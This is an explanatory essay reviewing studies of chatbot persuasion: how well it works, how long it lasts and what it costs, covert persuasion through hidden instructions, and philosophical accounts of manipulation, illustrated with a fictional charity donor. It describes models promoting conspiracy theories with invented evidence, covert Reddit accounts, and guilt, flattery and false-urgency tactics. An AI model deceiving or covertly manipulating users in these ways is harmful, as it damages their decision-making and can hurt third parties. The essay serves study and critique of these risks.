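Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. One model told to use fabricated information made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many supporting facts may run short of true ones. If so, a deployer could have a persuasive bot that rarely states falsehoods, provided somebody checks its claims. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, with no measurable loss of persuasiveness.

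However, listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about the same amount of persuasion. If the charity's bot gives Ruth the wrong price for a school meal, she probably won't notice, and the wrong price may persuade her as much as the right one would.

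### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Participants had text conversations with either an AI or a human, without being told which. Three of the four studies measured attitudes to UK policies. Random online workers moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI moved people further than any of these groups did, by between 4.6 and 8.2 points. Of the people who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the human groups.

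The researchers took several steps to help the human debaters. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, earned £30 an hour for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

After losing, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations alongside the attitude change each had produced, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but the attitude change they produced rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

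The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7).

The AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much it can write, rather than from better arguments sentence by sentence. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more. The chat platform also stopped the humans from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, and someone who could use prepared paragraphs might do better. Typing speed also doesn't limit a fundraiser talking to someone on a doorstep.

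The fourth study measured donations of real money. It compared an AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more.

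Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donation decisions. The objection is fair, because it is easier to give away a bonus that arrived a few minutes ago than £5 a month from one's wages.

### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI models could lead UK adults to act, including by signing petitions on causes such as electoral reform, nuclear disarmament and the treatment of mother pigs. The study had 14,779 participants. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation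 behind the petition, although the models had been instructed to seek signatures, not donations.

A chatbot's effect on attitudes was a poor guide to its effect on petition signing, and a comparison of prompts helps explain why. In the first experiment, prompting the chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a varied set of other persuasive prompts. Signing rose by about the same amount under both (12 and 13 percentage points).

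The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. Giving people facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and helping them plan when, where and how to act raised it by 21.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

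Participants' own reports fit this pattern. The more they said they had learned from a version of the chatbot, the more that version changed attitudes (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second). Reported learning had no such relationship with signing. The researchers suggest that changing someone's mind and mobilising someone who already agrees are different tasks.

This suggests that facts about child hunger would do more to improve Ruth's opinion of the charity's work, while asking "Would the 1st or the 15th suit you better?" would do more to get her to start the payment. A survey of her attitudes could miss the effect of that question entirely.

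The differences between strategies were fairly small, and even the weakest produced a large rise in petition signing. For actions like this, getting people into the conversation probably matters more than choosing the right technique. But signing a petition is free and takes a minute, so we can't tell from these results whether a chatbot could have similar effects on harder behaviours such as dieting or getting vaccinated.

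### How long the effects last

Several teams have followed up with their participants after weeks or months. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had people either talk with a chatbot or watch a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that residents of a US state pay. The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later.

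Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test before their main experiment on basic income. They paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably, then asked for their views again three weeks later. The table lists these results alongside those from the other experiments.

| Conversation | Time since | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 60% |
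| Political issues with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Immigration, Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| UK policies with AI, Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 14% |
| UK policies with humans, Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 5% (could be chance) |
| Donations with AI, Hackenburg and colleagues | 4.5 months | none detectable |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect lasting that long is evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The human persuaders' effect faded at least as much, which counts against the idea that AI persuasion is especially shallow.

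Whether it matters that the effect fades depends on what the deployer wants. A deployer who wants a signature, a purchase or a vote needs the effect to last only until the person acts. If Ruth sets up her £5 payment tonight, the money will leave her account every month until she cancels it, even if her view of the charity returns to what it was. A smoker who wants to quit needs a change that lasts for months, and none of these experiments tested whether the effect lasts that long.

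Repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it. Velez and colleagues found no clear increase in the effect over eight weeks of stealth persuasion, but their participants encountered the persuasive message only two or three times on average.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In the stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues paid registered voters from three US states to have at least ten conversations a week with an assistant, about anything they liked. A hidden instruction allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, and only in a sentence or two.

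The researchers chose basic income partly because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs, money and the effects of AI. They expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to the platform, which increased the share to 60% by the end. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Other political subjects would have offered fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

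Low exposure explains only part of the weak result (0.034 SD, against 0.36 SD for one overt conversation). Assignment to the stealth group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 pp. Dividing the average effect by this figure gives an estimate of the effect on the people whom the treatment reached:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ SD}$$

This assumes that the instruction changed views only among people who had such a conversation. The result is still only about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats offered more openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered few, but their views changed no more.

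The models were capable of larger effects. In a test before the experiment, a single direct conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other. The persuasion they delivered in ordinary use was much weaker. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 words in the overt one.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, while people in the stealth group might have read about basic income weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice as large. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after seeing the data and people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

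The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company that pushed harder could probably move people further than 0.034 SD, but its persuasion would be easier to detect and it might lose users.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

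A campaign has to pay for attention before it can persuade anyone. Chen and colleagues included this cost with a simple calculation:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of reaching one person}}{\text{share of those reached who change their mind}}$$

The cost estimate for a conventional campaign is based on a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. At $50 per thousand views, it costs 5 cents to reach one person. In the study's experiment, the persuasive video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The estimate assumes that an advertisement would achieve only 1% of this in real life, or 0.05 percentage points, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

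For chatbots, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- Facebook-style advertisements on Meta's platforms, with no payment for talking: $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter
- similar advertisements that offered $1 for a conversation: $2.64, or $53
- Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money: $2.39, or $48

These figures make chatbots look cheaper under assumptions that, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, favour the chatbot. The 1% for advertisements was the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 experts. The median was 14%, which would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues made no similar reduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that people who came from Meta engaged less with it than people on Prolific. A "persuaded voter" here means someone who supports a policy on college fees five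 weeks later, whether or not they have changed their vote.

The number of people willing to talk to the chatbot also limits how many voters it can persuade. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would persuade 5,500.

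Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation, and almost all the rest of the cost came from getting people to talk to it. A deployer who already has people's attention avoids most of that expense. By the same calculation, such a deployer would pay about $1 per person persuaded if the chatbot were as effective as Chen and colleagues assumed.

### The dispute over ordinary use

Many researchers and commentators conclude that the experiments overstate the danger. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. The research teams broadly agree that this is a serious limit. Hackenburg and colleagues note in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* that it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI if nobody had asked them to.

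*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and found few. In one campaign that CBS News covered, 1.7% of voters replied to a chatbot's texts, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce between 170 and 340 conversations of that length. Even at the higher reply rate that a vendor gave NPR, the great majority of voters ignore these messages.

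Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because advertisements aren't conversations and an election result has too many causes to reveal a small effect from any one of them.

One reason to take the experiments more seriously is that coaching, fundraising and sales systems often deal with people who have already chosen to engage, whereas the low reply rates show how hard it is to get strangers to talk about politics. A smoker downloads a coaching app to quit, and a shopper opens a chat because she wants a book. Ruth has given to the charity before, and she answered its text.

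Such people may also be easier to persuade to act, as existing supporters were in the petition experiments. More than a quarter of the matchmaking service's sales conversations ended in a payment. Without a control group, we can't tell how many of those customers would have paid anyway, but people clearly hold commercial conversations with an AI even when no researcher is paying them to.

Linch adds that laboratory tests may not show everything a model can do. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments as better than about 78% of human ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions. When researchers in Zurich covertly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, its accounts did better than about 98% of users at changing minds. The two tests measured different things, and the Reddit accounts also used false identities, which a laboratory study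 would rarely allow. But the people on the forum had asked to hear arguments and were unpaid. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and judges current AI to be more persuasive than an ordinary person but less so than a typical professional persuader.

The paid experiments are probably a better guide to the effect on willing listeners than on strangers. But they may overstate the effect even on willing listeners, because participants had a reason to finish the conversation, while people outside a study can stop whenever they like. A trial that randomly assigned some of a charity's past donors to hear from a persuasive bot would give a more reliable estimate.

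A small average can also hide large effects on a few people. The stealth treatment's average effect was a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale. That could mean everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in forty moved two points, from opposition to support, and nobody else moved. We can't use the average to tell these cases apart, because we never see how the same person would have answered without the treatment.

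Researchers can look for uneven effects by comparing groups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. Most of the group differences in the stealth experiment could be due to chance. These comparisons can find only differences between groups that the researchers thought to measure. They could miss a fundraising bot that persuaded one donor in a thousand to give away their rent money, because the average gift might barely change.

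## Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Attitude scales and donation totals measure how much a conversation influenced someone, but not how. A person might set up a £5 payment to a charity because its chatbot explained what the money buys, made them ashamed of hesitating, or falsely claimed that another donor would double the gift. The donation total would be the same in each case. Most people would call the explanation fair and the false claim deceptive. Shame is harder to classify because philosophers still disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

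### Kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The listener must also be able to follow the reasons, so a barrage of technical terms doesn't qualify, even if it is accurate.

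A manipulative message is also likely to change what someone believes, prefers or does, but it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues call this damage a "process harm" and count it as a harm whatever the person ends up doing.

Deception means causing false beliefs, and in this scheme it is one kind of manipulation. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that a supporter will double every gift made before midnight. If no such supporter exists, the chatbot has deceived her. If the supporter is real, but the chatbot keeps mentioning midnight so that Ruth won't stop to check her bank balance, the message may still be manipulative even though she believes nothing false. Simon instead contrasts persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which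 deceives them, so the case with the real supporter fits neither category.

Coercion takes away a person's choice, typically through a threat that nobody could be expected to resist, but leaves their reasoning intact. If Ruth's budgeting app froze her account until she donated, she would still understand her situation. Influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion isn't automatically manipulation. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* gives the example of a mental health assistant that appeals to social stereotypes.

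A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer would agree to it if told it had a 10% death rate. Some defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. *The Ethics of Manipulation* responds that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. An influence can be both a nudge and manipulation, because "nudge" describes a change in presentation and "manipulation" describes an effect on reasoning.

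Conversations often mix persuasion with manipulation or deception. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. It therefore makes more sense to classify messages, or even parts of messages, than whole systems.

### Manipulation as bypassing reason

One way to define manipulation is by contrast with rational persuasion. Rational persuasion works through a person's deliberation, so manipulation, as its opposite, must bypass deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be a pure example if it worked as well as people imagine.

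Taken literally, this definition excludes almost everything a chatbot can do, because Ruth reads its messages and thinks about them. It also excludes nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which most people regard as manipulative. Loosening the definition to cover any non-rational influence on deliberation makes it too broad. Manipulation would then include graphic warnings about smoking, asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, and dressing up for a job interview.

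El-Sayed and colleagues avoid part of this problem by allowing that relevant emotions belong in good reasoning. Sadness, for example, may be a clear-headed response to hungry children. But this kind of definition needs a test for which emotional appeals are legitimate, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

### Manipulation as a faulty mental state

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposes a test for manipulation. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone further from the ideals people try to live up to in their beliefs, desires and emotions. People want to believe what is true and attend to what is relevant. They want to desire most what they think they have most reason to do. They also want their emotions to fit the situation and draw their attention to what matters in it.

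Manipulation covers a wide range of tricks. A lie creates a false belief, and a red herring draws attention to something true but irrelevant. Noggle includes charity collectors who don't mention that most of the money goes on overheads, because they withhold a relevant truth from the donor. In another example, Jill is worried about losing her job, and her partner Jack reminds her of this while they are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. The reminder is accurate, but Jack uses her anxiety to get his way on an unrelated question.

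These ideals are the ones the influencer accepts, so someone who sincerely passes on a false rumour is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which it matters only whether the belief or emotion really is faulty.

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts most of this account but finds it too broad. In one fictional case, a president is unsure about approving torture, and an adviser points out that doing so would look tough and help win re-election. The adviser appeals to selfishness and makes the president a worse decision-maker, but does so by plainly stating the president's interests. Barnhill doesn't think this is manipulation, and proposes that manipulation must involve a faulty response of a kind that typically goes against the target's interests, or is likely to in the situation. On this version, a bot that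 makes Ruth too generous may be manipulating her, while one that makes her too selfish usually isn't.

The account may also be too narrow to cover nagging. A parent who finally buys a teenager a phone to stop the nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's more recent version treats giving in against one's better judgement as another kind of mistake that a manipulator can induce. That would explain the parent's case if the parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea, but it works less well if the parent reasonably decides that a quiet house is worth buying the phone for.

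### Manipulation as hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose view the encyclopedia describes as especially influential, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. They reason that people who know about an attempt to influence them can take it into account by discounting what they hear or looking for the other side. If the attempt is hidden, they can't do this, so part of the decision is no longer really theirs.

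The disclosure experiment with UK adults gives the hidden-influence view some support, because people's opinions moved roughly half as far when they learned the chatbot's aim and instructions. But the view also implies that the remaining shift wasn't due to manipulation, however crude the tactic behind it.

The standard objection to the hidden-influence view is that some manipulation happens in plain sight. Klenk makes this objection in *(Online) Manipulation*, using a case from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know what he is doing. A defender of the view can reply that Janice weighed an open appeal and gave in to a bad reason, which happens to everyone. This reply is consistent, but it excludes one of the most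 familiar uses of the word "manipulation".

Klenk also objects to what the view implies about people who see through a trick. Suppose a car salesperson plays on a buyer's pride, and the buyer notices. On the hidden-influence view, the salesperson hasn't manipulated this buyer, despite doing exactly the same thing to the previous customer, who noticed nothing. The view also tempts people to respond to manipulation by training the public to spot it instead of restraining those who do it. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this objection, but it wouldn't cover Janice's father.

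### Manipulation as indifference

Klenk instead identifies manipulation by why the influencer chose a method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have to do so. The method may reveal good reasons, but the manipulator would have used it even if it didn't. Klenk first called this influence "careless" but later preferred "indifferent" because, as Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, many manipulators plan carefully.

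This account applies well to the reward-model systems described earlier. Even when such a system selects a true and relevant reply, that reply could count as manipulative, because the system would have selected a misleading one if it had scored higher.

Under Klenk's definition, far too much may count as manipulation, since most sellers don't choose their methods to reveal a buyer's reasons, and parents of small children often don't either. Klenk accepts this breadth and treats "manipulation" as a neutral description, so calling something manipulative leaves open whether it was wrong. As a result, the term barely distinguishes a dishonest fundraiser from an ordinary shop assistant.

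The definition also has a gap, because it mentions only reasons *for* doing what the influencer wants. A charity might sincerely want Ruth to understand why children need her money, but steer every conversation away from her electricity bill. It isn't indifferent to her reasons for giving, so on Klenk's definition it isn't manipulating her. Requiring equal concern for her reasons against giving would close the gap, but it would also classify any advocate who argues only one side as a manipulator.

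Definitions of manipulation face so many counterexamples that some philosophers doubt it can be defined. Shlomo Cohen argues this in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), and elsewhere treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, none of which is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Barnhill suggests a more practical approach, identifying the feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether it is a problem.

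### Five conversations

The table applies the four accounts to five things a chatbot might do. Some of the verdicts are debatable.

| Conversation | Bypasses reason? | Faulty mental state? | Hidden influence? | Indifference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided facts | No | Yes, if they leave out something relevant | Only if the system seems neutral | Depends why it chose them |
| Guilt appeal for a children's charity | Only on the loose reading | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Usually not | Depends why it chose guilt |
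| Honest arguments for a secret sponsor | No | Yes, if the user wrongly thinks the advice is impartial | Yes | Not if it chose them to inform the user |
| Motivational interviewing towards the counsellor's goal | No | Yes, if it hides a weightier reason | Yes, if the goal or the steering is hidden | Probably not |
| Flattery before a request | Only on the loose reading | Yes, if the praise is inflated or irrelevant | Yes, if the user can't easily see its purpose | Probably |

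Everyone who argues for something leaves things out, so what matters is probably whether the listener can allow for the omissions. Ruth expects a charity's assistant to favour the charity, but she doesn't expect her budgeting app to do so. The number of facts matters too. In another of Barnhill's cases, a politician overwhelms an audience with acronyms and obscure programmes, then shows a chart with one alarming red line. The audience accepts the chart because it can't follow the details. The most persuasive chatbots in the large UK experiments made more claims than most people could check during the conversation. Even if every claim were true, Ruth might stop evaluating them and rely on her general impression.

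Guilt can be a fitting response. Barnhill contrasts the father who spoils Janice's holiday with one who tells her that it was wrong to embezzle money and that she should return it. Janice feels guilty in both cases, but her guilt is fitting only in the second. Similarly, Noggle doesn't count vivid descriptions of starving children as manipulative if the speaker aims to bring the listener closer to an appropriate response. So a true account of a hungry child needn't manipulate Ruth, whereas "children will go hungry tonight because of you" probably does. But this judgement depends on how much she owes distant children in a month when money is tight. People who think she owes them a great deal will find more guilt appropriate, so applying the faulty-state account to the appeal requires first settling that ethical question.

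The accounts differ most clearly when the sponsor is secret. Suppose the budgeting app gives Ruth only true and relevant reasons to support the charity, but doesn't mention that the charity paid for them. The app doesn't bypass her reasoning, and it also passes Klenk's test if its owner insisted on arguments that would inform her. But Ruth can't allow for the charity's interest because she doesn't know about it. The charity might reply that paying for the arguments doesn't make them any worse, but it has little reason to hide its sponsorship if they would work just as well with it disclosed.

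Motivational interviewing is hard to fault on most of the accounts because it draws out reasons that the person really has. The difficulty is that it can pass over other reasons. A counsellor who reflects a smoker's reasons for quitting, but not the reasons for smoking, is moving the smoker towards what both of them probably regard as the better decision, so on Noggle's account this isn't manipulation. When the charity's bot reflects "I'd like to help" and ignores "money's tight", it may be drawing Ruth's attention away from the more important fact. On the hidden-influence view, whether this is manipulation depends on whether she could easily notice the selection.

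El-Sayed and colleagues list praise and flattery among the features of AI models that build trust and rapport. Trust can make a person more open to both good and bad arguments. It is false to tell someone who once gave £10, "You're one of our most generous supporters". A sincere thank-you for the £10 is true and appropriate, but it isn't a reason to give £5 a month. In Barnhill's main example of manipulative flattery, an insecure president approves harsh policies after hearing that only a courageous leader would do so. The praise works by making the decision seem to be about the president's character. A chatbot could do the same by telling Ruth that generous people don't put things off.

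### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Noggle and Klenk both define manipulation in terms of what the manipulator is trying to do. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, likewise define it as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It isn't clear that a language model does anything deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different notifications and layouts and keeps those that lead to more purchases or votes. Such an algorithm could end up using the same guilt trip a human manipulator would have chosen, even though nobody chose it.

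If manipulation requires a human-like intention, the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, and a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by automating its persuasion. Some philosophers take a middle position, in which machines manipulate only in a looser sense or have "manipulation-like" effects. This provides a term for the guilt trip without establishing who is responsible for it.

One candidate is the deployer, in line with Fogg's view that a computer's persuasive intent comes from people. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that a manipulator may simply want someone to do something and be reckless about how to achieve it. A charity would fit this description if it told a model to get pledges, supplied a list of tactics that included time pressure, and never read the conversations. A more careful charity might forbid misleading appeals and test the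 bot, but the provider might update the underlying model the following week. Ruth may then still receive a guilt trip, even though the charity was neither scheming nor reckless.

The training objective can also help explain why a system sends a particular message. If training rewarded only pledges, the system uses a phrase because similar phrases produced pledges. This explains the phrase much as a salesperson's purpose explains a sales pitch. It would also let researchers test Klenk's question by checking whether the system would send a message that gave Ruth no reason to donate, provided it worked. However, habits from earlier training may survive, so the objective doesn't explain every message. A system that gets its goal from a prompt may have had no training in persuasion, in which case the prompt is better evidence.

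Klenk raises the possibility that machines can't avoid manipulating people, because they can't grasp what makes one thing a reason for another. The argument relied on a view of AI from 2018 and is now outdated. A current language model can explain why a child's hunger is a reason to donate and why an unpaid electricity bill is a reason to wait. It remains an open question whether anything in its training or instructions leads it to choose messages because they make such reasons clear.

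Manipulation can also be defined by its effects. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs as those *likely* to damage a person's decision-making, with no mention of intention. An unintended guilt trip clouds a user's judgement as much as an intended one, and a developer can test for likely effects before release without deciding whether the system has intentions. Because the definition depends on likely effects, one reader's unusual reaction doesn't change how an output is classed. An honest health warning isn't manipulative just because an unusually anxious reader panics, and a dirty trick still is if an alert reader laughs at it.

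Experiments mostly measure changes in opinion and behaviour, but the relevant effect is on reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments. Researchers would need another way to show that a person reasoned badly, which is much harder to measure than agreement on a 100-point scale.

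The effect-based definition and the search for intentions can be combined. A message's likely effect could determine whether it is manipulative, and the choices of the deployer and provider could determine how much blame each deserves. On this approach, the careful charity's bot did manipulate Ruth, but the charity is much less to blame than one that asked for guilt trips.

### What the choice of account changes

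How much manipulation an experiment contains depends on the definition. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal and, in one condition, told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they kept the covert goal but told the model not to deceive anyone or invent information. On the hidden-influence view, participants in both conditions faced manipulation unless they saw through the goal. On the faulty-state view, whether participants faced manipulation depends on what the model wrote to each of them. The control group read information cards that also favoured one option, so the baseline for measuring manipulation was one-sided information. Someone who regards selective facts as manipulative would say that the control group was manipulated too.

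A broad definition of manipulation covers more conversations but gives less information about each one. Noggle argued in 1996 that all manipulative action is blameworthy. Klenk's definition covers so many everyday exchanges that it can't support that conclusion, so anyone using it needs a separate argument that a particular case is wrong. A regulator who wants to ban manipulation outright needs a narrower definition, and the EU's AI Act has its own.

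The definition also affects what Ruth would have to prove in a complaint. If manipulation is hidden influence, she must show that the charity concealed its aim or method, and the charity can defend itself by pointing to a notice she saw. If manipulation means creating faulty mental states, the transcript may be enough to show that a claim was false or a guilt appeal overblown, although on Noggle's version she would also need evidence of what the charity itself believed. If it is defined by its likely effects, someone would have to run a trial on many users, which a regulator or provider could do but Ruth could not.

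Under the indifference account, the crucial evidence concerns why the system sent one message and not another. Ruth has only the message she received, but the charity or its provider may have the prompt, the training objective and the drafts that the reward model rejected. A rule based on this account would probably have to make them keep those records and explain why the system sent that message.

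## How persuasive techniques cause harm

Persuasive systems can cause process harms, which are wrongs in how they influence a person, and outcome harms, which are the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Suppose a charity's chatbot asks Ruth for £5. If it invents a supporter who will double her gift, it commits a process harm even if she can easily spare the money. If it tells her only the truth and she gives away the money for her electricity meter, it has treated her fairly, but she suffers an outcome harm when her power runs out.

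El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of outcome harm without process harm, in which an AI system offers someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder. Similarly, advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. The messages could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer who read only the messages would miss the harm.

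Process harm can also occur without a harmful outcome. Ruth might see through the invented supporter and delete the text, or she might believe it, give £5 that she never misses and feel pleased. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences may question whether this is harm. El-Sayed and colleagues answer that people commonly regard manipulation as wrong in itself, although other considerations can outweigh it. They add that manipulation makes bad outcomes more likely, because it limits a person's ability to make a well-informed choice.

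It is plausible that a model that tries to manipulate people more often does more harm, but the link may be weak. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites trials by Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 participants, in which how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to judge their effect on the people who read them.

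### People outside the conversation

Persuasion can also harm someone who never spoke to the system. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, good arguments convince a person to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. In another, an AI manipulates someone into attacking another person. In a more ordinary case, Ruth's monthly payment comes out of an account she shares with her partner, who may have been counting on the money.

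Similar risks arise in real conversations, even when nobody has given the assistant a persuasive goal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant. In some, the assistant described people in the user's life as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. It had heard only the user's side, and the people it described probably never knew about the conversation.

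Warnings and consent forms do little for third parties. Even if the charity explains its chatbot clearly to Ruth, her partner gets no explanation.

### False beliefs

The simplest way persuasion causes harm is by giving someone a false belief that they then act on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

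The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards barely interfered, as it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

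In the first experiment, participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This isn't very surprising, since it agreed with something they already half suspected.

Large changes in belief were more common in the debunking group than in the promoting group, a difference the averages obscure. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% in the promoting group. The chatbot could persuade many people that a theory had some merit, but it was better at getting people to drop a theory altogether.

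The most reassuring result is that correction reversed the increase in belief. After the first experiment, the researchers told people in the promoting group that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who feared chemical spraying ended at 10%. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes AI dialogues that also reduced conspiracy beliefs in the immediate aftermath of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

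I don't think this tells us much about ordinary use, where someone has to arrange the correction. Costello and colleagues knew who had heard the false claims and corrected those claims in the same session. A deployer that profits from a false belief has no reason to correct it, and by the time anyone else notices, the user may already have paid or voted.

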